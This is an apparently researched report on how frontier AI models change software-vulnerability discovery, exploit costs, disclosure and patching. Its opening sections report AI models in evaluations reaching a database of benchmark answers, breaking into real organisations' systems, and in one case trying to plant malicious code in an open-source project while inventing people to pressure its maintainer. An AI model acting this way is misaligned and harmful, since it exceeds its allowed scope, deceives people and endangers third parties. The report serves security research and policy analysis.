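Hugging Face did have active defenders. SiliconANGLE reported that the company detected the activity and stopped it on its own systems, but the models had already reached the database with the answers. This is the nearest thing to a test of frontier models against a defended network, and the defence limited the damage but did not prevent the breach. It is only one case, though, and the target was a set of test answers. A criminal group would have wanted something else and might have taken more care to avoid notice.

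The incident is a warning about benchmark scores too, since a model that can steal the answers does not need to solve the problems.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The models needed far less skill than ExploitGym measures, because they mostly found weak passwords and services that required no login. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed anything.

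In one of these cases, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one. That success rate is low, but an attacker who will accept any victim needs only a few careless targets, and a program can try thousands for very little money.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar problem in tests where AISI deliberately gave models open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, models went beyond the test and took actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases because somebody was alert.

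Nobody can calculate a success rate from these incidents, because the models did not choose their targets at random, most of the runs were never meant to touch a real system, and every run had at least some of the public safeguards off. But at least two real organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, which weakens the objection that range results are unrealistic because nobody is defending the range.

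### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheap ones such as DeepSeek. They calculated these costs, rather than observing what attackers paid, by multiplying each model's price per token by an assumed 100 million tokens per attack. Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers charge.

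AISI reports much lower costs than Aldasoro and colleagues for the same number of tokens. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate $1,000 to $2,000 for a model like Opus, more than ten times as much. The difference probably arises because a model in a long run mostly rereads the same material, and developers charge much less for text they have already processed. If Mythos Preview costs five times as much as Opus, a range run with it would cost about $425.

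Most attempts fail, so each success costs more than a single attempt. At three successes in ten attempts, each complete takeover by Mythos Preview would cost about $1,400 by AISI's way of counting and $17,000 to $33,000 by the other. A human expert working 20 hours at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $2,000, so the first version of Mythos Preview may not have been cheaper than a person. But skilled attackers are scarce, and someone with access to a model can run a hundred copies at once.

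A weak model's low price per attempt can be misleading for the same reason. Wang and colleagues published the average cost of an attempt for every model except Mythos Preview. The last column below uses those averages to give the cost per successful exploit, which is the cost of all 898 attempts divided by the number of exploits that worked.

| Model | Average cost of an attempt | Working exploits (defences off) | Cost per working exploit |
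|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $34.55 | 120 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | $25.43 | 54 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.40 | 7 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $9.02 | 12 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $21.76 | 15 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | $6.39 | 4 | $1,435 |

GPT-5.5 was the most expensive model to run, but it had the lowest cost per exploit. GLM-5.1 cost less than a fifth as much per attempt but more than five times as much per success. Defences also raise the cost. Only 21 of GPT-5.5's exploits worked with the standard protections on, at nearly $1,500 each, not counting the cost of repeating the runs.

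Even these figures overstate what the weaker models can do if readers take them to mean that more spending always produces more exploits. A model that gets stuck at the same point each time will not take over a network, even in a thousand runs at $1.19 each. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after half an hour, however long it ran. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a mid-range Claude model from seven months earlier.

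Cheap models do save money on easy targets, though. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker looking for weak passwords has no reason to pay for a better model. Falling prices therefore increase the danger first for organisations that neglect basic security, while well-defended ones have more to fear from improvements in the best models.

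### Who can use the strongest models

Anthropic gave the first Project Glasswing partners access to Mythos Preview from the start but did not put it on general sale. Mosk reports that Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries on 2 June 2026. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software got no access, nor did firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms already excluded.

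This kept most people from using the model itself, but other developers soon had similar models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks, and it finished AISI's range as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. Sceptics have used this to argue that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Mythos Preview was far ahead at producing complete exploits for V8, but on most other measures its lead over its closest competitor was short.

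OpenAI relies on filters to detect and block misuse. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on their benchmark with the default filters on, it produced no exploits. In 88% of cases, the filters stopped the model before it took any action. But the researchers used ordinary instructions and did not try to get past the filters, so the result reflects casual use and provides little evidence of how well the filters would stop a determined user.

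Filters that block exploit writing also hinder defenders, who write exploits to learn which flaws are serious and whether a fix works. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore relax the filters for people they have vetted, through programs called Trusted Access for Cyber and the Cyber Verification Program. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests under these programs, so the 157 and 120 exploits show what an approved user, or a criminal who had taken over an approved user's account, could get from the models in spring 2026. Ordinary customers would have got far fewer exploits.

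None of these controls works for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer's involvement. AISI says the developer cannot monitor such a model, ban a user or take it back, and that users can often easily remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before users change them. When CAISI and AISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks.

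A developer can still delay publishing a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first. Z.ai then published the model under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks allows some further testing, but most organisations need longer to find and fix their flaws.

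### How long defenders' head start lasts

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model with the most similar results and counting the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks that test isolated skills, a lag of four months. On the ranges, which test whole intrusions, it matched Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a lag of nearly seven months. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

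AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one because it is based on a handful of ranges, compared with 70 short tasks for the four-month figure. It is also uncertain whether the gap will change.

Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one of about the same ability would arrive between early August and early November, so it should already exist. But AISI warns that it measured the lag against models from before the big jump in April, and that open-weight developers may take longer to repeat that jump.

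GLM-5.3 suggests that they repeated at least part of it quickly. In August it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than the leading US models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and on ExploitBench it ranked third in Z.ai's comparison, behind those two. But CyberGym mainly measures whether a model can trigger a known flaw, and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Neither score shows that the model can take over a network. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.3's predecessor did best on short, self-contained tasks, so open-weight models may be furthest behind on whole intrusions.

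The lag sets an upper limit on the head start that defenders get from restricted release, and most of them get less. Suppose that nobody had yet found the flaw in Depot when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that the model could find it, and that an open-weight model could do the same five months, or 150 days, later. Harrow gets access on 2 June, after 56 days. It spends 20 days on the search and 41 on the patch. That leaves

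150 − 56 − 20 − 41 = 33 days

for 4,000 customers to install the update before anyone with a suitable computer can find the flaw for themselves. If Harrow had been a partner from the start, its customers would have had 89 days. If it never got access, it would have no head start at all, because it would begin searching on the same day as the attackers. (The search time and the exact lag are invented.) Shortening the lag by a month takes the whole month from the customers, unless Harrow can work faster.

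The real head start could be longer than such a calculation implies, because some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement and attackers may take a while to adopt a new model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) stresses that the gap between release dates, the time people take to switch models and the number of actual attacks are separate quantities. The head start could also be shorter, because an attacker who gets past the filters on a closed model does not have to wait for an open one, and a government may have its own models.

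Some evidence suggests that the head start was useful. Mosk found that after the launch of Project Glasswing, the probability that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70% for the firms with access relative to Chinese firms, and by about 60% relative to other large firms outside China. The firms with access had the best tool, large security teams and control over their own code. Harrow has only control over its own code, and its customers, such as the dental clinics, have none of the three.

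## When both sides have AI, who benefits from finding more flaws?

If AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, attackers probably gain for some years and then lose most of that gain. At first both sides work through unnoticed flaws in old code, and attackers find more of them than before. Once that backlog shrinks, they compete mainly over flaws that programmers have added recently. Defenders do better if they get stronger tools first or check their code before releasing it. Large firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview disclosed far more flaws in 2026, but there is no good evidence yet that attackers had fewer to exploit.

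### Does fixing flaws use up the supply?

Every large program contains flaws that nobody has found. New code adds more, and fixes remove some. If a program has five hidden flaws, fixing one removes a fifth of what an attacker could find. If it has five thousand, fixing one makes almost no difference, and attackers learn from the security notice about a flaw they would probably never have found themselves.

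In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that most software was closer to the second case. Publishing a flaw leads to attacks on people who have not updated, at a cost C_pub. If attackers find the flaw first, they can also use it secretly for a while, at an extra cost C_priv. A researcher who finds a flaw and keeps quiet avoids both costs unless someone else finds it, which happens with probability p. On the worst assumption, that the other finder is always an attacker, disclosure reduces the total harm only if

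p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

p has to be above 50% if secret attacks would do as much harm as public ones, but 10% is enough if they would do nine times as much.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that searching uses up flaws. If it does, people should find fewer new flaws in a given version of a program as it ages. The records for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 showed no clear decline. Combined data on 1,391 flaws from many programs did show a decline, with a half-life of roughly three years, but Rescorla thought this method exaggerated it. Even with that decline, postponing harm has some value, so at a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure was worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would do at least 12% more harm than disclosure.

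Rescorla doubted that secret attacks would add more than 12% to the harm, partly because they seemed likely to come to light within about a month. That reasoning looks less convincing now. The attackers who used the Oracle flaw in 2025 had weeks before a patch existed, which could easily add more than 12%. Rescorla also noted that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it, as Cloudflare could with bugs in its own systems.

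Two years later, Ozment and Schechter reached a different conclusion in *Milk or Wine*, which studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security a priority. They searched 7.5 years of its source code history to find when each of 140 flaws had entered the code, whereas Rescorla had relied on a database that often listed only recent versions as affected. Of these flaws, 87 were already there when the study period began. People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, so the supply seemed to be running down.

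The number of old flaws fell slowly, though. Half of those reported took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter used a statistical model to estimate that people had found 68% of the old flaws by the end of the study, which implies that about 40 were left. Meanwhile, new and altered code had introduced at least 53 new flaws.

Nobody recorded how hard people were looking for flaws, a weakness in the study that matters more now than it did in 2006. Reports could have fallen because researchers lost interest in old code. A better tool can also find flaws that earlier tools missed. Firefox's security fixes jumped in April 2026, after a steady rate in 2025 that might have suggested a nearly constant supply of flaws. An estimate that 68% of flaws are gone therefore applies only to flaws that people could find with the methods of the time.

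### Flaws in code that AI writes

AI also adds to the stock of flaws, because programmers now use it to write much of their code. Mosk cites three field experiments, with a total of nearly 5,000 developers, in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. If developers write a quarter more code with the same number of flaws per line, they add a quarter more flaws.

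AI-written code could also have more flaws per line than human-written code. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) tested GitHub's Copilot on tasks in which security mistakes are common, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. The security firm Veracode reported in 2025 that the more than 100 models it tested introduced a flaw in 45% of tasks, and that newer and larger models did no better. Both tests predate the current models and used tasks chosen to invite mistakes. Neither measured how programmers would have done on the same tasks, so the results do not show that AI writes less secure code than people do.

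The public record is inconclusive. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the number of critical CVEs was broadly stable from 2022 to 2025, while developers were getting used to coding assistants. But if flaws take as long to surface as they did in OpenBSD, most of those that AI wrote into programs in 2025 are still hidden.

Line count alone is a poor guide to how many flaws a program has. Ozment and Schechter found that versions of OpenBSD had between 0 and 33 reported flaws per million new or altered lines. They found no significant link between the amount of new code and the number of flaws. The version with the highest rate had added security features such as encryption, which may have attracted more scrutiny.

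A developer who uses AI to write code can also use it to review that code before release, when flaws are cheapest to fix and outside attackers usually cannot search for them. A flaw caught then never reaches users and needs no update that attackers could study.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The case for finding and fixing flaws depends heavily on Rescorla's p, the chance that a flaw will be rediscovered. When a critic objected that different people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Ozment (2005) soon used data on OpenBSD to dispute the assumption that two people are unlikely to find the same vulnerability.

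RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart got access to a private collection of just over 200 zero-days with exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) defines the collision rate as the percentage of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. For this collection, the rate was 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and only 40% over all 14 years, CyberScoop reported. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. By these figures, a government that kept a zero-day for its own use ran little risk that someone else would find it within a year.

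Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection was small and may have been unusual. The researchers could also see only the flaws that became public. If a second spy agency had found a flaw in the collection and kept it secret, it would not have counted as a collision, so the true rate may have been higher.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate in widely used software. Overall, more than one party found 12.7% of the flaws in their data, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser in 2009–17 to 21.9% for the Android phone system in 2016–17. (An earlier version gave 15% to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, before Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes.)

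One study covered browsers and phones, which attract many researchers who report what they find, whereas the RAND study covered flaws that someone had kept secret. Neither gives a rate that applies to all software. Herr and Ablon (2017) also stress in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the result depends on the length of time examined.

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. If everyone searched at random and at a steady pace, rediscoveries would be spread more evenly. The clustering could mean that people try the same new method or look at the same part of a program at about the same time.

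AI could increase rediscovery by making everyone search faster. If it multiplied the rediscovery rate behind RAND's 90-day figure by ten, a second party would find about 8% of flaws within 90 days, instead of fewer than 1%. The duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger may already reflect this effect, but some of those flaws were known before Anthropic's models found them, so the share of duplicates is not comparable with the RAND or Harvard figures.

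People who use the same model may also find the same flaws in a similar order. If so, the first person to run it on a program would find most of the flaws a second person could. Defenders would then have more reason to run it before attackers do.

### A race between attackers and defenders

The following illustration, in which all the numbers are invented, combines the hidden stock with the race to find each flaw. A widely used program has 1,000 hidden flaws, and programmers add 80 a year. Attackers find any given flaw at a rate a of 0.02 a year, which means they have about a 2% chance of finding it each year. Defenders find it at a rate d of 0.06. The probability that attackers find it first is

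a / (a + d) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06) = 25%.

Attackers and defenders together find 80 flaws a year, and attackers find 20 of those first. Since 80 new flaws are also added each year, the stock stays at 1,000. In the long run, the stock always settles at the number of flaws added per year divided by a + d. The table shows what happens if AI makes one or both sides search four times as fast.

| Who speeds up | Chance that attackers are first | Flaws a year to attackers, at the start | Hidden flaws in the long run | Flaws a year to attackers, in the long run |
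|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 20 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Defenders only | 8% | 20 | 308 | 6 |
| Attackers only | 57% | 80 | 571 | 46 |
| Both | 25% | 80 | 250 | 20 |
| Both, and AI doubles the number of new flaws | 25% | 80 | 500 | 40 |

When AI speeds up both sides equally, attackers still find one flaw in four before defenders do, but both sides find flaws sooner. Attackers find 80 flaws a year at first, up from 20. That rate falls to about 52 after two years and 32 after five, as fewer flaws remain to be found. By the time it returns to 20, attackers have found roughly 190 more flaws than they would have without AI. People who argue that equal access cancels out are right about the attackers' share and the long-run rate, but they leave out these extra flaws.

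Faster search by defenders also shortens the useful life of a secret flaw. If attackers find a flaw and nobody notices them using it, defenders need another 17 years on average to find it at the original rate, and about four at the faster one. (The table leaves this out, and treats a flaw as gone from the stock once either side has found it.)

Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, and both sides would probably find the easy ones early. That would make the surge sharper and shorter than in the example. Attackers may also be unable to use all the extra flaws they find, since they exploit only about 1% of those already public.

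### One way in, or every way in

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that cheaper search for flaws favours attackers even when both sides adopt AI at the same pace, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Rescorla describes an earlier mathematical version of this argument by the security researcher Ross Anderson, in which having many hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker.

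Suppose a server has ten hidden flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. If defenders have a 75% chance of finding each flaw before attackers do, their chance of finding all ten first is 0.75^10, or about 6%. Searching four times as fast as they did before would raise that to 45%. To reach 90%, they would have to search about 94 times as fast as the attackers.

That calculation assumes that one flaw is enough. If an attack on a phone needs three particular flaws, the same arithmetic favours the defender, who can block the attack by finding any one of them first. Attackers find all three first less than 2% of the time. How well Aldasoro and colleagues' argument applies therefore depends on how a system is built. It applies well to a file server like Depot, where one missing check lets anyone in, but much less well to Firefox, where an attacker generally has to escape a sandbox too.

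Software vendors have some advantages over attackers. Harrow has Depot's source code, and its engineers know that the upload page is only for account holders. They can test every new version before releasing it, and a single fix can protect all 4,000 customers. If an AI developer gives them early access to a new model, they can also start searching for flaws before most attackers.

But these are advantages for vendors, and many defenders, like the dental clinics, are only users. Attackers can read the same open-source code as everyone else. A vendor may also search less than is best for society, because much of the benefit goes to its customers and to other organisations that share its code. Aldasoro and colleagues see this as a reason to coordinate scanning and share the results.

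Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's 2019 paper *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* models attacks through software flaws. In the model, growth in investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. In a simplified version, each side independently finds a given flaw with probability p, so the chance that only attackers find it is p × (1 − p). With 1,000 flaws, attackers would on average have 90 to themselves when p is 10%, 250 when it is 50%, and 90 again when it is 90%. The number falls at high p because defenders miss few flaws.

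Most software is probably still on the rising part of that curve. Even Firefox and curl, which people have searched for many years, still had plenty of flaws to find in 2026. That doesn't show how much further the curve rises, and a small, carefully written program could pass the peak well before a large operating system does. Developers also keep adding code, so a program can move back along the curve if they add flaws faster than they search for them.

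Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson, in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), modelled several steps of an attack separately. They concluded that better discovery could help attackers more than defenders, and that automating exploits would help attackers more than automating patch writing would help defenders. Installing patches faster could matter more than either. Their conclusion about discovery is consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe's, because more searching can help attackers at today's level of searching and defenders at a much higher level.

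### What early access did for 13 large firms

Mosk's study offers the best real-world test so far, because it covers a period when some defenders had a much better tool than most attackers. It compares disclosures from 13 firms in Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with those from 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. The data span the six months before and the six months after the project's launch in April 2026. The comparison assumes that, without the project, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate.

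Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws a month per firm on top of the previous 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their previous level. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a test can confirm. This weighs against the idea that AI helps mainly with memory errors.

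The timing suggests that most of these were new discoveries. Firms usually reserve a CVE identifier once they have confirmed a flaw, and the median wait between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22. If firms had been releasing old reports, the wait should have risen. The average firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws per month before the launch and 32 per month afterwards. Mosk also tested a false launch date a year earlier and found no effect, so the two groups were not already diverging in the same way.

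The 120% figure is a less certain estimate of Mythos Preview's effect. The Chinese firms used for comparison are smaller on average, follow different disclosure rules and could not use Anthropic's other models. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the increase linked to Mythos fell to about 60%. It was about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle and Intel, but that estimate is less precise and uses data ending in May, before many firms had published much of what they found. Disclosures clearly rose, but the estimate of Mythos's contribution depends on what one assumes the firms would have disclosed without it.

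Outside researchers also changed what they worked on. Those who had searched only the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. They were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. If this holds up, vendors without access gained some scrutiny from researchers displaced by AI. However, the drop in reports on Glasswing firms' code may have partly begun before the launch, and for the researchers most focused on those firms it amounts to only about one fewer flaw every two years.

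Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures slowed repairs. Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a large disclosure programme, about as quickly as before. But this comparison covers only flaws that firms have fixed and published. The increase in disclosures implies about 470 more a month across the 13 firms, while all the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Many of the rest may still be unfixed.

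### Did attackers lose anything?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Mosk found that after the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Together with the 70% fall in the chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public, this looks like strong evidence that the firms were finding flaws before attackers could use them.

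However, of the flaws the 13 firms published each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. That was 1.7% of the roughly 380 flaws the firms had been publishing a month. If the firms publish two thirds more and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.0%. If the firms publish 120% more, it falls to 0.8%. That is a drop of 40% to 55%, even though attackers exploit as many flaws as before.

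Mosk calls this dilution, and it could explain the whole change. The measured fall of about two thirds is larger than 40% or 55%, but the margin of error includes both. Dilution affects zero-days especially strongly because vendors often learn of them when someone detects an attack, whereas flaws found by scanning code usually weren't being attacked. Adding thousands of flaws found by scanning therefore lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically.

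If early access took flaws away from attackers, the number of zero-days should fall as well as the share. It is too early to expect a clear result. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used in 2026 before the launch, and the Glasswing firms have only about four a month. Mosk's comparison of counts covers two months after the launch, so about eight would be expected at the usual rate. Even if the rate had not changed, chance would produce four or fewer about one time in ten, so a real halving could easily go undetected. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms' products, but not a moderate rise or fall.

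The choice of comparison group adds uncertainty. In the main period, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months, against 59 of the Glasswing firms'. Investigators typically notice attacks on Chinese products 175 days after a flaw's publication, but usually notice attacks on Glasswing products by the day of publication. The comparison with large firms outside China avoids that problem and shows a similar fall over three months, but not a statistically clear one over one month. Mosk describes the decline as suggestive.

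A standard scoring system rated the extra flaws just as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers had more flaws and more ready-made code to choose from, but there is no sign that they exploited more flaws. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws that promise the best return. If AI also makes intrusions cheaper, the extra disclosures could matter more than they did in 2026.

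Mosk's data also end when a vendor publishes a fix, so they do not show whether customers such as the dental clinics installed it.

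## What happens when exploits arrive faster than patches?

Attackers can use a published flaw against every system whose owner has not installed the fix, and owners often take weeks to finish installing it. Estimates of when attacks start range from seven days before the patch to 80 days after the flaw becomes public, mostly because the estimates cover different flaws and measure from different dates. If AI cuts the time before attacks start from months to days, far more systems will still be unpatched when they begin. A further cut from days to hours would expose fewer additional systems, because most are still unpatched after a few days.

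### How a fix helps attackers

When Harrow published its patch, it also showed attackers roughly where the flaw in Depot was. They then only had to write the exploit, and AI models got much better at that in 2026.

N-days may therefore do more damage than zero-days, though zero-days get more attention. A group with a zero-day has some reason to use it sparingly, since every attack risks exposing it. Once the flaw is public, that reason disappears and other groups can exploit it too. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's document-sharing program SharePoint before the patches came out in July 2025, and three more started afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. deSouza (2026) adds in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that espionage groups linked to China have become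 quicker at building exploits and passing them to one another.

Attackers also keep using n-days for years. Verizon looked at 991 flaws on CISA's list that attackers had tried to use in the past 12 months. For nearly half of them, attempts occurred almost every day of the year, and only a fifth of that group had entered the CVE list in 2024 or 2025. Most of these attempts probably fail because the target installed the fix long ago. But an automated attempt takes almost no effort, so attackers have little reason to stop.

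### Minus seven days, five days or 80 days

The lowest figure for time to exploit comes from Google's investigation firm, Mandiant. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting vulnerabilities, on average, seven days before a patch was released. Help Net Security reports that the average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024.

Garrity uses VulnCheck's list and gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. The *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) from Rapid7, another security firm, gives a median of five days for 2025, down from 8.5 days.

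| Source | Flaws counted | From | To | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Flaws that Google knows attackers used | Release of the patch | First use | Mean of −7 days (2025) |
| Garrity | All 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the half-year, whatever their age or severity | Publication of the CVE | Earliest evidence of use | Median of 80 days (early 2026) |
| Rapid7 | High and critical flaws that were published and listed by CISA in the same calendar year | Publication of the CVE | Listing by CISA | Median of 5 days (2025) |

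People often read Google's figure as meaning that a typical exploited flaw is a zero-day. It doesn't have to mean that, because a few extreme cases can move a mean a long way. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws ten days after the patch, and one flaw 160 days before it. The mean is

(9 × 10 − 160) / 10 = −7 days,

although attackers came after the patch nine times out of ten. (The numbers are invented.) Mandiant's cases also lean towards the kind of attacker who hoards zero-days, since Mandiant (2026) bases its report's statistics on investigations of targeted attacks.

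VulnCheck's median is high for a different reason. It includes old flaws that attackers have only just begun to exploit. About 30% of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year, and 55 for more than four years. Without these older flaws, the median would be much lower.

Garrity interprets the drop in the median from 120 days to 80 as a sign that attackers are getting faster, but Garrity's counts by age only partly support this. Attackers had used 38% of the 2025 flaws within 31 days of publication, and almost the same share, 39%, of the early 2026 ones. The median fell because flaws more than a year old dropped from 36% of the total to 30%, while those between one month and one year old rose from 26% to 32%. A surge in new CVEs could produce that shift without any attacker working faster, because attackers would have more young flaws to choose from.

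The share of flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%, which doesn't fit well with the idea that zero-days are becoming dominant. The share first exploited between one and 31 days after publication rose from 9% to 15%. Faster exploit writing should show up first in this window, so the increase may be the most interesting result in the data. However, it covers only half a year, and investigators sometimes discover later that an attack began earlier than they thought, which would move some flaws into the zero-day group.

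Rapid7's five-day median describes flaws that attackers exploit quickly, because requiring publication and CISA listing in the same year excludes nearly all the slow ones. A flaw published on 1 December counts only if CISA lists it within the month. Some of the counted flaws still took much longer, since the mean was 28.5 days. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) points out that the CISA listing date is only an upper limit on when exploitation began. Rapid7's median would therefore fall if CISA's staff added entries faster, even if attackers were no faster.

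Rapid7 also argues that the warning time has collapsed. It counted flaws that a standard scoring system rated at least 70% likely to be exploited within a month but that nobody had yet seen in attacks. The count fell from 338 in 2024 to 65 in 2025, and Rapid7 concludes that attackers now use such flaws almost at once. But it also reports that average scores fell a lot in 2025, which alone would leave fewer flaws above the 70% line.

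The Rapid7 figure is probably the best of the three for deciding how long a new and serious flaw can wait, because it leaves out old flaws. Shaffer and Voicu reach a compatible result using CISA's whole list. After excluding flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication, they found that the risk of a first attack on day 90 is between a tenth and a quarter of the risk on day one, depending on the assumptions.

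None of these series isolates the effect of AI. The Google and Rapid7 figures stop before the strongest models appeared, and Kutscher does not think breaches in 2025 were the direct result of AI.

### Why installing a fix takes weeks

Verizon used scans of more than 13,000 organisations to see how they handled flaws on CISA's list, which they have the most reason to fix. In 2025 they fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38% the year before. They patched another 58% on only some of the affected machines and left 16% entirely unfixed. The median time to fix a flaw on every affected machine rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only the flaws that were fully fixed, so a typical flaw would take longer.

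Single machines are patched much sooner. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of nine days to close one instance, meaning one flaw on one machine. Both figures can be right, because the whole job isn't finished until the slowest machine is patched. If each of ten servers independently has a 50% chance of being patched by day nine, the chance that all ten are patched by then is about one in a thousand.

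Abbasi works for Qualys, which supplied Verizon with over a billion patching records and sells tools to automate patching. In those records, instances of CISA-listed flaws rose from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025, across roughly the same number of organisations. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, those organisations closed nearly 60% more instances within 28 days than they had the year before. But the number still open after 28 days more than doubled, from about 80 million to 184 million. Instance counts somewhat exaggerate the extra work, since one update can close several flaws, but patching teams were clearly doing more and still falling further behind.

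The breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) took place between November 2024 and October 2025, and the patching data end with 2025, so both predate the jump in CVEs. Rapid7's *AI threats are here* (2026) counted 8,539 new high and critical flaws in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number newly exploited stayed at about 40. Someone has to read the notices for these flaws and work out which ones apply before any patching starts.

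In every year, between 60% and 70% of instances were still open after a week. Verizon suggests that this might be a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that no organisation can beat. runZero (2026), whose reviewer used to run the vulnerability response section at CISA, agrees that no sizeable company can fix every listed flaw quickly and concludes that companies have to choose which to fix first. The data support a limit on how organisations patch now, with people approving changes and waiting for a suitable time to make them, but don't show that a different process would have the same limit.

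People have good reasons to delay patching. A patch can break other software, so careful organisations test it first, and installing it may mean stopping a service that customers or patients are using. The dental clinics' technician was waiting for a quiet weekend because a failed update on a weekday would have left dentists without X-rays. deSouza notes that patching medical devices and industrial control systems often requires coordination with the supplier and is sometimes not feasible.

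Other systems will never get patches for newly found flaws because their manufacturers no longer support them. These include old routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network. CISA issued a separate directive on these devices, BOD 26-02. They also tend to lack software that watches for intruders. Kutscher describes spyware called BRICKSTORM that attackers install on network devices, where it has stayed for nearly 400 days and routinely survives clean-up efforts. Patching such a device late shuts out new intruders but may leave an existing one inside.

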